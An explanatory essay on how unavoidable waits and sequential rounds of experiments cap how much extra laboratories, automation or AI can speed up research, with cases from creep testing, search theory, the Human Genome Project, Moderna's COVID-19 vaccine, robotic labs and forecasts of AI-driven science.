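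Vivek Lam and colleagues tested the usual formulas for how batteries age with time and temperature against data from 232 commercial cells of eight types, some of them stored for up to 13 years. In 2025 they reported that the types aged very differently and that the formulas did not describe all of them well. Electric cars spend most of their lives parked, so a quick cycling test can miss much of their batteries' ageing.

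### When to trust an accelerated test

An accelerated test is useful only if it causes the same kind of damage as normal use. Researchers can check this by cutting open specimens from fast and slow tests and comparing them under a microscope. They can also test at several temperatures. If the time to failure stops following the expected formula as the temperature falls, a different process is probably causing the failures. Both checks need some specimens that failed slowly, which is why NIMS's collection of broken bars is useful. Surrogate measures of ageing in animals need the same kind of evidence.

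The second safeguard is to limit extrapolation. Kimura regards creep predictions as reliable up to about three times the length of the tests. Reactors designed to last 60 years need strength values for 500,000 hours, so the tests must run for up to 20 years. Predictions within the threefold limit can still be wrong. In 1995 the European committee had some data on Grade 91 beyond 50,000 hours, but its estimate for 100,000 hours was about 10% too high. A sensible planner would use a smaller factor for a material whose structure is known to change, and would be especially careful with one that nobody has tested for long.

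Engineers should also keep testing some specimens under realistic conditions after the accelerated test has produced a result. Operators of many nuclear power plants do this by placing samples of the reactor vessel's steel closer to the core than the vessel wall. The samples receive neutrons faster than the wall does, so operators can remove and test them before the wall is as damaged.

Regulators can approve a material in stages while such tests continue. *Code Qualification of Alloy 709 for High Temperature Reactor Applications* describes a plan to qualify a new stainless steel as data arrive, first for 100,000 hours, then for 300,000 and finally for 500,000. Under the threefold limit, the three stages need tests of about 3.8, 11.4 and 19 years. Argonne National Laboratory's *FY25 Status Update on A709 Code Case Testing at ANL* reports that five creep tests for the first stage finished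 in fiscal year 2025.

This approach takes most of the long test off the research programme's critical path. If designers can start work with a 100,000-hour rating, they wait 3.8 years instead of 19, and the remaining 15 years of testing run alongside the reactor's design, construction and early operation. But they risk a late result forcing them to lower the operating temperature or replace parts, as happened to the owners of plants built with chromium steel.

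## How many rounds must follow one another

The shortest time a programme can take is roughly the length of a round multiplied by the number of rounds. Surrogate measures, accelerated tests and faster-growing organisms shorten the rounds. More laboratories can sometimes reduce the number of rounds instead, because a team that runs more experiments at once may need to change its plans less often. How well this works depends on why the programme needs several rounds.

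### Repeated attempts, rankings and searches

Some programmes need many rounds only because most candidates fail. Suppose each candidate drug has a 5% chance of working and the team learns nothing about the others from a failure. A team that tests four at a time needs 5.4 rounds on average to find one that works. Testing 20 at a time takes 1.6 rounds on average, and testing 100 at a time almost always takes only one.

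Extra laboratories also help with rankings. Suppose chemists want to rank compounds by potency but know each potency only within a range. *Round-Competitive Algorithms for Uncertainty Problems with Parallel Queries* (Erlebach, Hoffmann and de Lima, 2021) describes a method that first measures the smallest group containing at least one compound from every pair with overlapping ranges. Every plan needs at least that many measurements, since the chemists cannot order an overlapping pair without measuring at least one of the two. The remaining ranges do not overlap one another, so the chemists then measure only those that contain an already measured value. The method takes at most twice as many rounds as a team would need if it knew in advance which compounds to measure. Doubling the measurements per round therefore roughly halves the guaranteed maximum number of rounds.

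More laboratories help much less with a search along an ordered range. Suppose a team wants to know which of a million narrow intervals contains a threshold, such as the concentration at which a protein starts to clump. A test at any concentration shows whether the threshold is above or below it. In each round, N evenly spaced tests divide the remaining range into N + 1 parts, and the results rule out all but one. The search therefore takes log(1,000,000)/log(N + 1) rounds, rounded up.

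| Tests per round | Rounds | Tests in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |

Snir's *On Parallel Searching* (1985) showed that no other way of placing the tests does better in the worst case. N laboratories make the search only about log₂(N + 1) times as fast, so 999 laboratories make it about ten times as fast. Finishing in one round would take 999,999 tests.

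Real searches are often shorter. A biologist with 150 frozen samples from an evolving population might want to find the first one that contains a certain mutation. Testing one sample at a time takes up to eight rounds, testing 12 at a time takes two, and testing all 150 at once takes one.

### The price of a speculative experiment

A team can also save a round by running speculative experiments, which it starts before it knows whether it will need their results. Suppose biologists know the first gene in a chain of five, with one gene in each of five layers, and want to trace the rest. Testing a gene shows which of the 20 genes in the next layer it switches on or, for a gene in the fifth layer, whether it affects the trait being studied. Following the chain takes five tests in five rounds, because each result identifies the gene to test next.

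The biologists could save a round by testing all 20 genes in the fifth layer without waiting to learn which one matters. Once they had traced the chain that far, they would already have the answer. Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4*, worked out the exact price of such savings. For k dependent steps with m options each, a team that wants to be certain of finishing in d rounds needs

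(k − d)m + d

tests. With k = 5 and m = 20, this gives 5 tests in five rounds, 24 in four and 81 in one. Each round saved costs m − 1, or 19, extra tests.

This many tests are enough, because the team can follow the chain for d steps, with one test per round, and test every gene in the other k − d layers. To show that no plan can manage with fewer, Huseynzade imagines an opponent who makes up each result when the team asks for it, keeping all the results consistent. The opponent numbers the genes in each layer and answers that every gene switches on the gene with the same number in the next layer. Testing a whole layer then gives no clue to where the chain is. If the opponent instead gave the same answer for every gene in a layer, the team would learn where the chain goes next without knowing where it entered.

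The opponent breaks this rule only when the team tests the gene the chain has reached, and then sends the chain to an untested gene in the nearest later layer that has one. The team cannot test that gene until the next round, so the chain stops at most once per round. It passes through a layer without stopping only if the team has tested all m genes there. Therefore, at most d layers need as few as one test, and each of the others needs m. Huseynzade also used Lean, a program that checks proofs, to verify the theorem.

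Speculation needs this few tests because the 20 genes in a layer are the same whichever gene came before. In drug chemistry, each molecule may have 20 possible modifications of its own, so the number of possible experiments multiplies at every step. Covering five steps in one round takes 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 = 168,421 tests. Gerbner and Keszegh (2011), in *Path-search in the pyramid and in other graphs*, proved that the best worst-case strategy for such a tree is to test as many complete levels as possible in each round. The last column below follows from their result, and the middle columns from Huseynzade's. Each laboratory runs one test per round.

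| Rounds | Tests, same options whatever came before | Laboratories needed | Laboratories needed if every result opens its own options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 21 |
| 3 | 43 | 15 | 21 |
| 2 | 62 | 31 | 421 |
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 168,421 |

Six laboratories are enough for the 24 tests because the team can spread the speculative ones over all four rounds. In the tree, the team can't choose the speculative tests until it knows which branch it is on. With 21 laboratories it can still cut five rounds to three, but cutting them to one takes 8,000 times as many laboratories.

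These figures are for a team that must be certain of success. A team that can guess well needs fewer tests if it accepts some risk of failure. Suppose the biologists can narrow each of the last four layers to three genes, with a 90% chance per layer that the right gene is among them. A single round then takes 13 tests instead of 81 and succeeds 66% of the time. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, modelled the same choice for product designers and found that the best mix of parallel and sequential tests depended on what a test costs, how long it takes and how much the designers know beforehand.

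### When even huge rounds do not help

Theorists have also studied how many rounds a problem needs when each round can include an enormous number of tests. In *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, Balkanski and Singer (2018) studied a problem like finding the lowest point of a bowl. The bowl has one dimension for every setting the team can adjust, and a test measures its height and slope at one point. With one test per round, a team can walk downhill, and its error after r rounds is at worst proportional to 1/√r. Halving this worst-case error takes four times as many rounds.

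Balkanski and Singer proved that, for bowls with sharp creases and very many settings, adding tests to each round does not improve this rate. In their hardest examples, the best settings are hidden in several blocks. The height depends only on the block with the largest term, and fixed handicaps favour the earlier blocks. Until the team knows the answer to one block, almost any test it chooses reveals nothing about the blocks after it. The team therefore works out about one block per round, however many tests it runs. Arkadi Nemirovski had published a similar result in 1994, which Balkanski and Singer discovered only after finding their own.

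Their proof covers searches with fewer rounds than roughly the cube root of the number of settings. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, extended it to the square root and found a method that benefits from parallel tests beyond that point. If a problem has a million settings and the first guess may be wrong by as much as 1, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 100 rounds with or without parallel tests. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about a million rounds with one test each, but about 10,000 with the parallel method. These figures ignore constant and logarithmic factors. According to *Gradient-Free Methods for Stochastic Convex Optimization with Stochastic Functional Constraints* (2026), theorists have since proved that no method can do much better than the parallel one.

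The theorem has little bearing on a laboratory with only a few settings to adjust. With three settings and ten values of each, a team can try all 1,000 combinations in one round. With 20 settings there are 10²⁰ combinations, so the team has to use the results of each round to choose what to try in the next.

Some problems with many parts need few rounds. Suppose a team wants to choose the best 50 of 1,000 sensors, and each sensor adds less information the more sensors are already in place. The usual "greedy" method picks the best sensor, then the one that adds the most to it, and so on for 50 rounds. Balkanski and Singer, in *The Adaptive Complexity of Maximizing a Submodular Function*, found a method whose number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of sensors. In each round, the team tests many random sets. If the sets do well, the team keeps the best one. Otherwise it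 discards every sensor that adds little on average, which removes a large share of the sensors at once.

The fast method guarantees only about a third of the best possible value, while the greedy method guarantees 63%. *A polynomial lower bound on adaptive complexity of submodular maximization* (2020) proves that a method with few rounds must fall short of 63% by an amount inversely proportional to the number of rounds. A team that accepts a reasonably good answer may therefore need far fewer rounds than one that wants the best guarantee.

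All these results are about the hardest problems of their kind. They show that no general method can always make up for fewer rounds by using more laboratories. A planner cannot use them to work out how many rounds a particular programme needs, because real problems often have patterns that a team can exploit, and researchers usually know something about the answer before they start.

### What batches cost in practice

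Experiments with search software suggest that running tests in moderate batches loses little. In Bayesian optimisation, a program fits a statistical model to the results so far and suggests which settings to test next. If it chose the ten highest-ranked settings, they might be nearly identical. One remedy, used in *In-Context Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025), is to choose one test, predict its result, and add the prediction to the data as if it were a measurement before choosing the next test.

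*tidyHEBO* (Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets, 2026) compared batched searches with one-at-a-time searches on 19 benchmark tasks. It scored each search by how far it was from the best result over the whole run. The typical score was 9% worse with batches of up to two, 10% with up to four, 25% with up to eight and 34% with up to 16.

Searching in batches wastes some tests but can still save a lot of time. On a test function in *Efficient Conditioning* (2026), 150 tests run one at a time got to within 4.7 of the optimum, while 15 well-chosen batches of ten got to within 10.7. But in the time taken by 15 batches, the one-at-a-time search would have completed only 15 tests and still been about 35 away. Batching can also waste very few tests. In simulations of X-ray pulses from a laser-driven plasma, *Batch Bayesian optimization of attosecond betatron pulses from laser wakefield acceleration* (2026)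 found that batches of one, four and eight gave similar results for a similar number of simulations.

The first few chances to learn from results usually help the most. Peng and Yang (2026), in *Feedback Rounds and Query Costs in Sparse Product Pure Exploration*, studied searches for a few useful settings among many, where each noisy measurement combines several settings. With the same number of measurements, a search in four batches succeeded in 1,070 of 1,200 simulated cases, and a search in two batches succeeded in 779. In one example, their formula implies that a search in a single batch needs about 6.5 times as many measurements as one with unlimited batches, and a search in two batches needs about 1.9 times as many. A search in three batches needs no more than the unlimited one, apart from constant factors that the formula leaves out.

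Batches also waste time when tests differ in length, because the team waits for the slowest. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes asynchronous methods, which choose a new test as soon as one finishes. If each test is equally likely to take four or eight months, ten laboratories that wait for one another would start a new round about every eight months. If they didn't wait, each laboratory would start a new test every six months on average, though the software would have to choose each test without the results of those still running.

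### When the next step needs what the last one made

Huseynzade's theorem assumes that a team can run any experiment in any round. The biologists can test a gene in the fifth layer on the first day because the gene already exists. They could not do this with the tenth generation of a mouse strain, or with a crystal that has to grow on a seed cut from the previous crystal. A team cannot speculate, however many laboratories it has, when the next experiment needs a physical product that does not exist yet.

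Speculation can still remove most of the time spent waiting for test results. Suppose a mouse breeder needs five generations of ten weeks each, and tests the adults for three weeks in every generation before choosing which to mate. The programme takes 65 weeks. It takes 53 if the breeder mates all the candidates as soon as they mature and later discards the offspring of those that fail the test. This requires more cages and saves four of the five waits for results, but it doesn't shorten the 50 weeks the mice need for pregnancy and growing up.

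### A second lifespan test

The invented drug programme had a total work of 700 weeks and a critical path of 172. Suppose the team now wants to take the best of its four candidates and try four new doses of it in a second lifespan test. This adds 4 × 150 = 600 weeks of work and 150 weeks to the critical path:

T1 = 700 + 600 = 1,300 weeks

T∞ = 172 + 150 = 322 weeks

The two programmes have almost the same largest possible speed-up: 4.07 for the first and 1,300/322, or 4.04, for the second. But the earliest possible answer comes after 6.2 years in the second programme, compared with 3.3 in the first. A planner who wants to know when a result will arrive therefore needs to estimate the number of long rounds, even if the ratio is already known.

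The team could shorten this programme by overlapping the two tests or by speculating.

| Plan | Batches of mice | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first test to finish | 8 | 322 weeks |
| Choose the best candidate after 100 weeks | 8 | 272 weeks |
| Continue with the best two after 100 weeks | 12 | 272 weeks |
| Test the new doses of all four candidates from the start | 20 | 172 weeks |

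Choosing after 100 weeks relies on an interim look, an analysis of the data before the experiment ends. Fewer than half of untreated mice would normally have died by then, so the team could miss a drug that works late in life. Continuing with two candidates requires four more batches but makes the team less likely to drop the right one. Each extra look also raises the chance of a false alarm, to about 8% for two looks at the usual 5% threshold, so statisticians require stronger evidence at an early look. Developers of COVID-19 vaccines also overlapped stages of testing.

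The last plan brings the programme back to 172 weeks, but uses 16 batches of mice for the new doses instead of four. It works because the team can list the doses in advance. If chemists had to use the first mice's results to design a new drug for the second test, the team could not start that test early, however much it spent.

Starting a long test early saves at most the time of the steps it skips. In the invented programme, the team could start a lifespan test of its best compound straight after the cell screen, and another after each of the first four rounds of optimisation. These five extra tests would take 750 laboratory-weeks and save at most 20 calendar weeks, and only if one of the unfinished compounds proved good enough. An early start saves much more time when the steps before it take years. For example, drug companies save up to two years by running the rat cancer study alongside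 their clinical trials.

Staggering cohorts shortens the wait to start testing a new idea, but it doesn't increase the number of rounds that can build on one another. If a lifespan test takes three years, a 12-year programme can fit at most four successive cohorts, each designed using the results of the one before. This is true whether the programme starts a cohort every year or one big cohort every three years. But a new idea waits six months on average for the next cohort with yearly starts, compared with 18 months when cohorts start every three years.

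### Samples as time already spent

A stored sample lets a team use time that has already passed. Examples include frozen neural progenitors, old mice in stock, broken steel bars, and the frozen bacteria that let Lenski's colleagues restart evolution from generation 20,000. Austad and colleagues suggest a ten-year study of blood and ageing, which researchers could complete now if someone had stored samples ten years ago and tracked the donors' health since. Extra laboratories could then speed up the work a great deal by analysing all the samples at once.

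Stored samples save time only if their history includes the conditions the experiment needs. Stored blood, for example, cannot show the effect of a drug that none of the donors were taking. Samples may also deteriorate or run out, and the people who stored them may not have recorded what a later team needs to know. Stored samples often help with the first round of a programme but not the second, which may need animals or materials with a different history.

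Planners can deliberately build up a stock in advance, but only if the wait does not depend on the question being studied, such as the time it takes untreated mice to reach old age. This takes a lot of space. To supply 100 mice aged 20 months every month, a breeder has to house at least 2,000 at a time and start raising them long before anyone knows which drugs they will receive.

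## Checking the estimate against programmes that had ample laboratories

A genome project, a vaccine programme and two kinds of robotic laboratory show how the method performs when laboratory capacity is not the main shortage. Each had enough money or automation to remove many of its queues, so the remaining waits help show which delays more laboratories would not shorten.

### Sequencing the human genome

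The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA, began in October 1990 with a budget of about $3 billion and a planned finish in 2005. It finished in April 2003, after twelve and a half years instead of fifteen.

Laboratories can do almost all of the reading in parallel. The machines of the time read only several hundred letters at a stretch, so researchers broke the DNA into millions of overlapping fragments, copied them in bacteria, read them separately and used computers to fit them together. The bacteria grew overnight and each machine run took a few hours, but researchers rarely needed the result from one fragment to read another. A rival company, Celera, read 27 million fragments in nine months with roughly 300 machines, which would have taken one machine about 200 years. If it took three weeks to get a fragment from raw DNA to a finished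 reading, T1/T∞ for this part of the work was in the thousands.

The public project took much longer because it spent most of its first eight years mapping the chromosomes and developing cheaper methods. In 1990, reading the whole genome would have cost far more than the project's budget. Machines introduced in 1998 separated fragments in thin capillaries that refilled automatically, instead of in slabs of gel that technicians poured by hand. The project's coverage of the genome then rose from about 10% to more than 90% in about fifteen months, a tenth of the project's duration. By June 2000 its laboratories were reading 1,000 letters a second, enough to read the genome once in less than six weeks. More money in the early 1990s could have bought more of the old machines, so the project waited for better ones mostly to save money.

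Some of the work was harder to divide. The June 2000 draft was full of gaps, and researchers took almost three more years to close most of them and correct errors. About 8% of the genome was still missing in 2003, mainly long repetitive stretches whose fragments look alike. Extra machines of the same kind would have produced more fragments that nobody could place. Another consortium published a complete sequence in 2022, using machines that read tens of thousands of letters at a time.

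### A COVID-19 vaccine in 342 days

The United States authorised Moderna's mRNA vaccine for emergency use 342 days after the virus sequence was published. Moderna (2020) gives the dates up to the first injection, and *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020), from NIAID, the US government institute that helped develop the vaccine, gives the start of the large trial. According to Moderna's *Briefing Document Addendum*, by 25 November volunteers in that trial had been followed for a median of 63 days after their second dose, so half had received that dose by about 23 September.

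| Stage on the critical path | Dates in 2020 | Days | Days that more staff, sites or volunteers could not remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | 11–13 January | 2 | – |
| Make the first batch | 13 January – 7 February | 25 | – |
| Test the batch | 7–24 February | 17 | 14 |
| Prepare the first trial | 24 February – 16 March | 21 | – |
| Early trials | 16 March – 27 July | 133 | 42 |
| Large trial, until half had a second dose | 27 July – 23 September | 58 | 28 |
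| Safety follow-up | 23 September – 25 November | 63 | 61 |
| Analysis and review | 25 November – 18 December | 23 | – |
| Total | | 342 | 145 |

The last column is an estimate that allows 14 days for the usual sterility test, which gives any microbes time to grow. The early trials needed 28 days between doses and about two weeks for antibodies to rise. The large trial needed another 28 days between doses, followed by the two months of follow-up that the FDA required. If everything else had taken no time, the vaccine would have been ready in 145 days, 2.4 times as fast as it actually was.

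The programme was this quick partly because its stages overlapped. The first trial was due to follow its 45 volunteers for a year after their second dose, so waiting for it to end would have taken until spring 2021. Moderna was already making vaccine for the second trial when the first volunteer got an injection. *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* dates the start of the second trial to 29 May. According to Moderna's slides on its development plan, the large trial did have to wait for second-dose results from the first trial at the chosen dose, a safety report from the second, and evidence from animals. The US government paid for large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

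The large trial enrolled 30,420 people at 99 sites, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*. Its organisers used forecasts of local outbreaks to choose sites where volunteers were likely to be exposed to the virus. NIAID still could not predict when the result would come, because the number of cases depended on the epidemic as well as on enrolment. The main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second dose. There had been 95 by 7 November. Healio's *FDA committee recommends authorizing second COVID-19 vaccine in US* (2020) reports 196 by 21 November, 185 of them in the placebo group. The trial recorded more cases in those two weeks than in all the time before, as infections surged across the country and more volunteers passed the 14-day mark.

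The 95 cases were already enough to show that the vaccine worked, but it took until about 23 November for half of the volunteers to reach two months of follow-up. The cases could therefore have arrived about two weeks later without delaying the authorisation. Tripling the number of volunteers would have produced more cases without bringing the authorisation forward. Enrolling the same number faster would have helped more. The first half took about 30 days to enrol, so enrolling everyone on the first day could have saved up to a month, provided enough people had fallen ill by late October.

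The two months were partly a matter of biology and partly a choice. Krause and Gruber (2020) explained their FDA office's reasoning in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects that vaccines plausibly cause generally start within six weeks, and doctors then need time to notice and assess them. Two months was also the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection wouldn't fade almost at once. The World Health Organization had proposed three months, which would have delayed the result until about 23 December. Some of the FDA's outside advisers thought two months too short, according to the agency's slides (2020). With a six-week rule, the follow-up would have ended on 4 November, and the result would then have had to wait for enough cases.

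Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial on the same day as Moderna. They enrolled about 44,000 people and gave the doses 21 days apart, as *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* describes. The FDA authorised their vaccine on 11 December, a week before Moderna's. Moderna's doses were also a week further apart, which matches the difference in authorisation dates, although the companies' trials and applications differed in other ways too.

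Counting from January 2020 leaves out years of earlier work. The vaccine was Moderna's tenth against an infectious disease to reach a clinical trial, and more than 1,400 people had taken part in trials of the others. Researchers had also learned from earlier coronaviruses how to stabilise the spike protein that the vaccine encodes. A new kind of vaccine against an unfamiliar virus would have had a longer critical path.

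### Protein synthesis in a robotic laboratory

In the cell-free protein experiments by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, the natural wait was less than a day per round. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed mixtures of DNA, cell extract and other ingredients. Robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory prepared the mixtures in plates with 384 small wells, incubated them and measured how much fluorescent protein each mixture made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

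OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports tests of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. The work took six months, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* by Smith, Wong and colleagues. The cheapest mixture made protein for $422 a gram, down from the previous best of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

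Most plates incubated for 20 hours. The six main rounds used 480 plates, and incubating them one after another would have taken 400 days. If all the plates in each round had incubated together, the six rounds would have needed five days of incubation. The project took about 180 days, so unavoidable incubation made up about 3% of its length. A round took a month on average, but about 20 days in the last two months, when the team completed three.

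People did a lot of work between and during rounds. They checked by hand how well the robots dispensed different solutions, bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract. When the laboratory was busy with other work, incubations ran to as long as 30 hours. Treating 30 hours as the natural length of the reaction would therefore count time spent queueing as part of T∞. If everything besides the 20-hour incubation took a day per round, six rounds would take 11 days.

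It is less clear how many of the rounds were necessary. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, after the team gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and a new paper describing the previous best mixture. The better template and extract arrived at the same time. Some of the improvement might have come earlier if the team had started with all of these. The result may also depend on the protein. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, it produced detectable amounts of nine.

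### What acceleration factors measure

Developers of self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots run them, often report an "acceleration factor". Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, define it as the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs. In the studies they reviewed, the median was 6 and the range was 1.3 to 100. These figures compare only the number of experiments, and don't account for how fast the robots work or how long each experiment takes.

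Software can cut the number of experiments by a large factor and still make the search take longer. Suppose random sampling needs 60 experiments to find a good alloy, the software needs ten, and each experiment takes a day. With one laboratory, the software cuts the search from 60 days to ten. But random sampling doesn't use earlier results, so a team with 60 laboratories could run all 60 experiments at once and finish in one day. Software that chooses one experiment at a time would still need ten days, though letting it choose in batches could shorten that.

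Studies most often compare the software with random sampling, which is a weak substitute for an experienced chemist. In one of the few comparisons with people, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature for a synthesis, and the software needed ten. In another, 50 chemists got 15% higher yields than the software in their first five experiments, but the software overtook them by the fifteenth. Software tends to gain more when there are more settings to adjust. Only seven of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list came from new physical experiments. The rest came from replaying old data or from simulations.

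Some claims do concern calendar time. *The convergent laboratory* reports that the team that tested 30 catalysts in parallel found a record-breaking one in five weeks, and that conventional methods would have taken an estimated 60. This twelvefold gain came from both parallel testing and a better choice of experiments, and its size depends on the 60-week estimate. To make such claims comparable, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that reports of throughput state how long a batch takes, how many devices ran in parallel and what failed attempts cost.

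### Berkeley's A-Lab and its furnaces

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders by mixing ingredients and heating them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lab tested 355 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and made 41 of 58 target compounds.

The laboratory had four furnaces, each with room for eight samples. A furnace took over two hours to warm to 300 °C, then heated faster, held its final temperature for four hours and cooled naturally. The 355 samples needed at least 45 furnace loads, and the four furnaces were available for a total of 68 furnace-days, so an average load could have taken up to a day and a half.

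More furnaces would have shortened the campaign considerably. For each target, software trained on published recipes generated up to five initial recipes, which did not depend on any results from the laboratory. These initial recipes produced 35 of the 41 successes. The laboratory used the same temperature for all of a target's initial recipes, so with 58 furnaces, one for each target, it could have heated all the initial samples at once. A single X-ray machine would then have needed about a day and a half to scan up to 290 samples at eight minutes each. The other six successes came from recipes that the software chose based on earlier failures, so they needed at least one more round.

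Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets the laboratory failed to make. The team reground some of the products by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more targets. Longer heating might help with others, so the critical path for the full list could be longer than for the targets the laboratory made.

Other chemists, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions at random. The predictions had assumed a fixed order. They also found the automated analysis of X-ray patterns unreliable. In an *Author Correction*, the A-Lab team later reported that a manual check had confirmed 36 of 40 successes and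 was inconclusive for the other four. The team also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily to science. Even 36 compounds in 17 days is more than two a day, but that rate measures how fast the laboratory makes chosen compounds and is little evidence of how fast it discovers new ones.

The group has since built a version for materials that air would spoil. Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* that a heating cycle takes 21 hours on average. For each sample, dispensing the powder takes 19 minutes, mixing it takes 20, and grinding it and preparing it for X-rays takes 37. The two furnaces hold six samples each, so the campaign's 352 samples needed at least 30 cycles, or 26 days of heating, even with both furnaces full. Adding furnaces would not shorten a round, but it would raise throughput until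 there were about six, because the grinding station can handle only 34 samples in 21 hours.

### Where estimates go wrong

Planners can mistake institutional delay for natural delay, especially if they take durations from past programmes. Before 2020, the usual example of a fast vaccine was the mumps vaccine, which was licensed in 1967 after about four years of development. Anyone who had treated four years as the natural minimum would have overestimated the time for a COVID-19 vaccine more than fourfold. Developers of earlier vaccines often waited for funding, finished one trial before planning the next, and built factories last. Asking what would go wrong if a wait were shorter helps to distinguish the two kinds of delay. Shortening the COVID-19 vaccine's safety follow-up could have hidden a late side effect, but holding the votes on Alloy 617 more often would not have changed how the metal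 creeps.

Estimates also tend to leave out repeats after failure. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs a chemistry laboratory. One evening, an operator asked it how many experiments it could finish in the almost 11 hours until the next morning. The agent estimated 11 to 13 if nothing went wrong, but considered eight to ten more realistic because some measurements would fail, and each failure would add 45 to 55 minutes.

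Failures delay a programme more when many experiments run side by side. If the next round needs the results of 20 experiments and each has a 10% chance of failing, there is an 88% chance that at least one will need repeating, which doubles the length of the round. With spare laboratories, the team can run two copies of every experiment from the start, which cuts the chance of a repeat to 18% if failures are independent. A second copy doesn't help when the design is wrong, because both copies fail.

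Moderna took 342 days with a vaccine that worked at the first attempt. Sanofi and GSK announced in December 2020 that their candidate had produced too weak a response in older people, and they had to reformulate it and run another trial. European regulators approved a later version in November 2022. Governments had paid for several candidates at once, so one company's failure did not hold up vaccination everywhere. An estimate based on Moderna's dates should therefore also account for the other candidates developed at the same time.

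A new method can also remove a wait the planner had counted as fixed, as fast growth did for KDP crystals. The A-Lab's furnaces need most of a day, but *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that heats a strip of thin film with a laser in about 15 seconds, including moving the sample into place. Taking the X-ray data adds about ten seconds, and working out what has formed and choosing the next conditions takes between 20 seconds and two minutes. For that system, faster software would save more time than faster heating. However, the laser makes thin films, and a team that needs several grams of powder for a test battery would still need a furnace.

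## What forecasters of AI-driven science say about the limit

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up science enormously and critics who doubt it mostly agree that experiments take time and that some must be done in sequence. They disagree about how many must be done that way, how often thinking can replace a slow experiment, and how much of today's delay comes from institutions. Few estimate how much time goes to waiting on experiments, but some of their forecasts imply an estimate.

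### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that "powerful AI" would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He uses the term to mean millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Each copy would work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and could direct experiments through robots or human staff.

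Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as CRISPR gene editing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, because they depend mainly on talent. The same few researchers often make several of them, sometimes in small projects that nobody thought promising. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei also thinks that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time.

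The CRISPR example is good evidence that slow experiments were not the main obstacle in that case. It is weaker evidence about treatments that follow from a new tool, which still need trials in animals and people.

Amodei accepts that experiments have a latency and that researchers must repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. A hundred years in one and a thousand years in ten are both hundredfold speed-ups, so only a minimum duration, not a cap on the speed-up, would rule out the first and allow the second. He is in effect predicting a huge rise in throughput, with a latency of several years for the longest chain of discoveries.

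Amodei allows about a year per drug for clinical trials, and "a few tries". Three such trials in a row would fit into five years. Amodei also expects better drugs to need smaller trials. The number of patients needed usually falls with the square of a drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. This shortens enrolment but not the time each patient takes to respond.

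Amodei adds that the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, which took nine months to approve, arguably should have taken about two. After Moderna's first injection, the intervals between doses and the wait for antibodies made up 70 days of the critical path. To approve the vaccines within two months, regulators would have had to decide before most volunteers in the large trial had their second dose, and without the safety follow-up. Whether that would have been wise depends on how much risk regulators should accept, and faster research cannot settle that question.

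### How much waiting the forecast allows

As with the tenfold rule, research can go S times as fast only if the waits that are not shortened take up at most 1/S of its present calendar time. The last column below assumes that everything else goes 100 times as fast, which is the top of Amodei's range for thinking speed.

| Forecast | Speed-up | Largest share of waits if everything else takes no time | Largest share if everything else goes 100 times as fast |
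|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years of progress in 10 | 5 | 20% | 19% |
| 50 years in 5, or 100 in 10 | 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 years in 5 | 20 | 5% | 4% |
| 100 years in 1 | 100 | 1% | 0% |

The shares apply to the longest chain of dependent work.

Natural or required waits take up less than 10% of the time in some real programmes and more than 10% in others. Unavoidable incubation took up about 3% of the protein project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, so that project could go ten times as fast even if incubation took just as long. The longest required creep test took up about 32% of the Alloy 617 project, and natural waits and required follow-up took up 42% of Moderna's vaccine programme.

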